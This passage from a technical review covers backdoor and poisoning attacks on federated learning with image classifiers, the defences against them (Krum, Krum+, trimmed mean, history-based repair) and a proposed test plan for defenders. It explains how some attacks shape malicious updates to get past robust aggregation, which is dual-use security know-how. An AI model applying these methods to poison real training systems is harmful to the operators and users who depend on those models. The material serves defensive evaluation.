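*When Clients Are Orchestrated*, a study from September 2026, gives the attacker more knowledge. A coordinator collects the updates of all malicious clients before the server receives them, alters them and keeps a log, which it uses to adapt from round to round. The coordinator knows the server's aggregation rule and defence. It doesn't see the honest clients' data or updates, so it estimates them from the unaltered updates of its own clients. Some of the malicious clients try to lower overall accuracy, while others try to cause particular mistakes.

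One of the defences tested against the attack was MUD-HoG, which classifies clients by their gradient history. On MNIST, accuracy under MUD-HoG fell from 92.6% to 9.2%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. According to the study, earlier defences assume that attackers don't collude, and the coordinator breaks that assumption.

The study's defence also uses information from earlier rounds. The server compares each client's update with the same client's updates in a window of those rounds and isolates clients whose updates are inconsistent. It then estimates what those clients' parameters were before the attack and uses the estimates to repair the model. This restored accuracy to about 90% and took at most a twentieth of the computation needed for retraining.

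The repaired model is a useful result, but the defence still relies on clients having been honest in earlier rounds. A client that has been malicious since the first round has no honest updates to compare with. The study's system model also suits a history-based defence, because the malicious set is fixed and every client takes part in every round. In a harder test, the attack's coordinator would know the length of the history window and could change which clients it controls.

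### Getting selected by Krum

Krum treats an update with many close neighbours as honest. *Fall of Empires* showed that an attacker can exploit this, but its attacker computed malicious updates from the honest ones. The attacker in *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, August 2026) does not need the honest updates. It knows that the server uses Krum or Multi-Krum, and it has data similar to the honest clients'. It trains clean models on this data to estimate where honest updates lie, then shapes a backdoored update to fit among them.

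They compared this attack, Krum-Proxy, with a simple scaled backdoor and with constrain-and-scale, a 2018 attack that penalises unusual updates during malicious training. The attack success rates were:

| Aggregation | Scaled backdoor | Constrain-and-scale | Krum-Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.5% | 100% | 95.6% |
| Krum | 7.9% | 76.0% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 5.4% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

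Against Krum, the new attack also left the model's ordinary accuracy at 91.8%, compared with 71.3% under constrain-and-scale, so an operator would be less likely to notice it. Its success rate averaged 88% over all 100 rounds, which is lower than the table suggests. Against Multi-Krum, it was barely more successful than the 2018 attack, which had already succeeded.

Subramanian and colleagues put exactly three malicious clients among the ten in every round and gave the server the correct value, $f = 3$. Krum failed even though no round had more malicious clients than the server assumed. If each round's ten clients were drawn at random from the 100, with 30 of those malicious, about 35% of rounds would contain more than three malicious clients. The experiment did not measure how much worse those rounds would be.

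### Hammer and Anvil: cleaning the model after training

A year earlier, *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had tested an even better-informed attacker, who sees every honest update before sending its own and knows the defence's settings. Each run had 20 clients, all taking part in every round, with one, two, four or eight of them malicious throughout. On CIFAR-10, one malicious client was enough to break Krum, which selected the malicious update in every round. Two were enough to break a rule that takes the median of group averages. With eight, the backdoor succeeded against clipping at every limit tested, and the strictest limits only delayed it and reduced accuracy by up to 20 points.

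The proposed response, Krum+, combines two defences. During training, Krum should reject updates that are far from the honest ones. After training, the server fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean examples, which should remove backdoors that came from smaller updates. The fine-tuning clips the gradients and repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate.

The argument behind it uses two thresholds. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Krum removes any backdoor with $\delta > \delta_1$, and fine-tuning removes any with $\delta < \delta_2$. An attacker can succeed only if

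$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1.$$

The combination is therefore guaranteed to work only if $\delta_2 > \delta_1$, so that no gap remains. If Krum stopped every backdoor with $\delta$ above 5 and fine-tuning removed every one below 3, a backdoor with $\delta = 4$ would survive both. Fenaux and colleagues leave open how large the gap is.

The results for a trigger made of a small pixel pattern were:

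| Malicious clients out of 20 | Attack success with Krum alone | After fine-tuning on 2,000 images | After fine-tuning on 500 images | Accuracy after 2,000 | Accuracy after 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.9% | 11.7% | 9.7% | 76.2% | 64.1% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 10.9% | 14.7% | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 19.1% | 17.1% | 74.9% | 58.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 36.3% | 20.2% | 76.0% | 63.4% |

Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as successful if the attack's success rate is below 50%. By that standard, Krum+ succeeded every time, including on uneven data and on MNIST. But an operator may not accept a trigger that still works 36% of the time. Ordinary accuracy is also lower than with plain averaging, which reached 83% to 85%.

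To copy the defence, an operator needs:

- an $f$ at least as large as the malicious count, which for Krum means at most eight of 20 clients;
- clean data amounting to 1% to 4% of the training set, gathered independently of the clients;
- a gradient limit for fine-tuning, which was 5 with 500 images and 2 with 2,000 (without one, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 ruined the model and left the backdoor in place);
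- at least 20 to 25 passes over the clean data.

Two problems remain with the argument. First, a backdoor's survival may depend on more than the size of the update, as Anticipate showed by accounting for later honest training. Fenaux and colleagues reason that their attacker already sends the largest update Krum will accept, which should be the hardest to remove, but they didn't optimise an attack to survive both steps together. A separate attack designed to resist fine-tuning kept a 36% success rate. Second, Krum stops large updates in theory, yet the model replacement attack got past it and cut accuracy to 10%. Fine-tuning then repaired most of the damage.

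The first threshold would be less reliable if the number of malicious clients varied. In an exposed round, Krum may accept an update at any distance, so $\delta_1$ has no upper limit and the guarantee depends on fine-tuning alone. The tests did not cover this case because the number of malicious clients stayed constant within each run.

### How the schedule can reverse a ranking

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks, tested the same defences under two schedules. On CIFAR-10, ten of 100 clients were malicious and the server drew ten per round. In the sustained attack, malicious clients attacked whenever the server drew them, for 300 rounds. In the burst, they attacked in a single round and scaled up their updates. The success rates of a fixed-trigger backdoor, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack window, were:

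| Defence | Sustained attack | Single burst |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 0% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100% |

Krum would look better than the trimmed mean in a test with only the sustained attack, and worse in a test with only the burst. Dao and colleagues attribute Krum's failure to the scaled updates lying close to one another. That explanation would fit an exposed round, but their description does not make clear how many malicious clients took part in the burst. Taken literally, it means that all ten attacked in the same ten-client round, so Krum had no honest update to choose.

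The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the sustained attack uses about 300 malicious updates while the burst uses at most ten, and only the burst scales its updates. Krum stopped both attacks on handwritten characters.

A clearer example is the distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious client trains on a different fragment of the trigger. In its original evaluation, all the attackers took part together. When Dao and colleagues drew participants at random instead, the attack's success rate under plain averaging was 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for an ordinary trigger with the same number of pixels. The attack was more successful and lasted longer when they had the attackers take part together again.

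They therefore prefer a fixed pool of malicious clients that the server selects at random, which they consider more practical. They also give each client its own data. Sharing one data set among malicious clients makes durable attacks such as Neurotoxin stronger, so a tester should state whether the malicious clients shared data.

BackFed also recommends setting the server's learning rate, the fraction of the combined update that the server applies, between 0.4 and 0.6. A high rate lets an attacker establish a backdoor faster, but it also lets honest clients overwrite the backdoor faster once the attack stops. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to establish and lasted longer. The recommendation is based on a fixed-trigger attack against plain averaging, so an operator using another aggregation rule should test the rate too. The benchmark itself uses 0.1 for defences that have such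 a rate, which may make some backdoors in its tables look more durable than they would be at the recommended setting.

### What the 2025 benchmarks leave out

Zhang and colleagues ran 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, data set, training algorithm and data split in their 2025 benchmark. That is far broader coverage than most papers offer, but all the clients took part in every round. The two benchmarks compare as follows:

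| Condition | Zhang and colleagues | Dao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious count varies within a run | No | By chance, plus a single burst |
| Equal attack budgets across schedules | Only one schedule | No |
| Attacker knows the defence | In some attacks | No |
| Heterogeneous data | One even and one uneven split | An artificial split and natural splits by user |
| Attack success over time | No separate measure | Peak, late average and lifespan |
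| Honest clients excluded | No | Yes |
| Delay to detection | No | No |
| Worst-round accuracy | No | No |

In BackFed, the backdoor's success rate varied widely over time. Under the sustained attack, it averaged only 11.3% in the last 30 rounds against Robust Learning Rate, a rule that can reverse the step for parameters on which clients disagree, but it peaked at 100% at another point in the run. During the attack, the success rate was higher with the trimmed mean than with plain averaging, but afterwards it stayed above 50% for only 20 rounds, compared with 263 for plain averaging.

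False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector BackdoorIndicator caught 67% to 100% of malicious updates, depending on the attack, but only 11% to 14% of the updates it flagged were malicious. On handwritten characters, its false-alarm rate in rounds without attackers was 99.1%. Multi-Krum had the best results on CIFAR-10. It caught about 83% of malicious updates, and about 83% of the updates it flagged were malicious, but the server knew how many updates were malicious in each round, which a real operator doesn't.

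Both benchmarks report single figures without showing how much results varied between repeated runs. Backdoor tests also tend to start the attack late in training. BackFed's attacks on CIFAR-10 begin after 2,000 rounds of clean training and another 300 attack-free rounds with the defence in place. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) starts its attacks near convergence, at round 1,000, and notes that this matches other attack papers. A late start gives defences that use information from earlier rounds an attack-free history to learn from, but a real attacker may start sooner.

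### A test procedure

A defender can cover the missing conditions without inventing new attacks.

1. **Fix the draws.** For each random seed, make one list of the clients selected in every round, and use it for all schedules and defences. Differences between runs then can't come from a lucky draw.
2. **Equalise the budget.** Give every schedule the same number of malicious updates. Include schedules that stay within the tolerated number and, where the draws allow it, one that exceeds it.
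3. **Check that the attack works.** Run it against plain averaging first. Fenaux and colleagues found that the distributed backdoor reached only 1.4% with no defence at all, so its failure against Krum+ is no evidence for Krum+. Dao and colleagues found coding errors in several published attacks, and fixing one of them made the attack much weaker.
4. **Measure the trigger on a clean model.** Some attackers optimise the trigger itself. In BackFed, one such trigger fooled up to 60% of test images before any poisoning had begun, and no aggregation rule can prevent that.
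5. **Let the attacker adapt.** Give it the rule, the value of $f$ and the clipping limit. Let it choose its attack and strength on separate seeds, then measure the result on fresh ones. A stricter version also shows it the honest updates.
6. **Change the data split.** In one set of model-poisoning tests on MNIST by Zhang and colleagues, the median's average accuracy was 91.9% with an even split and 52.3% with an uneven one.
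7. **Report the worst schedule.** Averaging the two BackFed columns gives 40% for Krum and 42% for the trimmed mean, although an attacker who could choose the schedule would reach 76% or 83%.

If a defence uses information from earlier rounds, the tester should add clients that build up a good record before attacking, pause to recover their reputation, or hand the attack over to other clients.

Five seeds are a reasonable minimum. If results have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds, the average of five runs still has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so small gaps between schedules could be due to chance.

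### A test plan for a clipped trimmed mean

Suppose an operator has 100 clients, draws 20 per round for 2,000 rounds and expects at most ten to be malicious. By the sampling formula, $f = 7$ keeps the chance that any of these rounds is exposed below 5%. The test assumes that 20 clients are malicious instead. If all of them attacked whenever the server drew them, about 36 rounds would be exposed.

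| Item | Setting |
|---|---|
| Defence under test | Trimmed mean with $f = 7$, after clipping to a fixed length taken from an attack-free trial |
| Comparisons | Trimmed mean without clipping; plain averaging with and without clipping |
| Attack budget | 160 of 40,000 updates |
| Attacker's knowledge | Global models, the rule, $f$, the clipping length, and which of its clients are in the round |
| Attacker's goals | Lower accuracy, with a constant direction over rounds; plant a backdoor that survives later training |
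| Data | One even split and one strongly uneven split |
| Repetitions | Five seeds, plus separate seeds for tuning the attacks |
| Total | 400 attacked runs and 40 without an attack |

The budget is 0.4% of all updates, slightly below the 0.5% with which Anticipate succeeded in its best-known test. The attacker spends it in five ways:

| Schedule | Malicious updates | Exposed rounds |
|---|---|---|
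| Steady | 1 in every tenth round up to round 1,600 | 0 |
| Early | 4 in each of the first 40 rounds that include enough malicious clients | 0 |
| Late | The same, starting at round 1,600 | 0 |
| Over the limit | 8 in each of 20 rounds that include at least eight malicious clients | 20 |
| At the limit | 7 in each of those 20 rounds, and the remaining 20 updates spread over three others | 0 |

A random draw includes eight or more of the 20 malicious clients about once every 55 rounds, so the attacker nearly always finds 20 such rounds before round 1,700. If a list of draws has fewer than 20 by then, the tester replaces the list for every schedule. Every attack therefore ends at least 300 rounds before training does, which leaves time to measure recovery.

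The operator should set the pass marks before the first run. The values here are examples, and a medical model might need stricter ones:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-round accuracy | Largest gap to the attack-free run with the same seed, at the same round | 5 points |
| Final accuracy | Average gap over the last 30 rounds | 1 point |
| Attack success | Peak, value at the last attack, and values 100 and 300 rounds later, minus the clean model's rate | Below 10% after 100 rounds |
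| Delay to detection | Exposed rounds before the result with $f = 8$ first differs unusually from the result with $f = 7$ | 3 exposed rounds |
| Honest clients excluded | Share of each honest client's values that survive trimming | No group below half the average |

The last measure needs adjusting for a trimmed mean, which drops individual values rather than whole clients. With $f = 7$, it drops 14 of 20 values for every parameter, so an average client keeps only 30% of its values even without an attack. If speakers of one dialect keep less than 15%, the model is probably learning little from them.

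The operator can also use the results to decide what to change. If the defence passes when the number of malicious clients is at the limit $f$ but fails when it is higher, $f$ is too low. Raising it to 9, the maximum for 20 updates, would cut the possible exposed rounds from about 36 to about one. If the defence also fails at the limit, the attack works within the guarantee, as PoisonedFL did, and a higher $f$ may not help. The operator then needs a different defence, clean data for repairing the model, or stricter control over registration. If the defence fails only on the late schedule, using vetted clients for the last rounds may be enough, provided honest training still has time to undo earlier damage.
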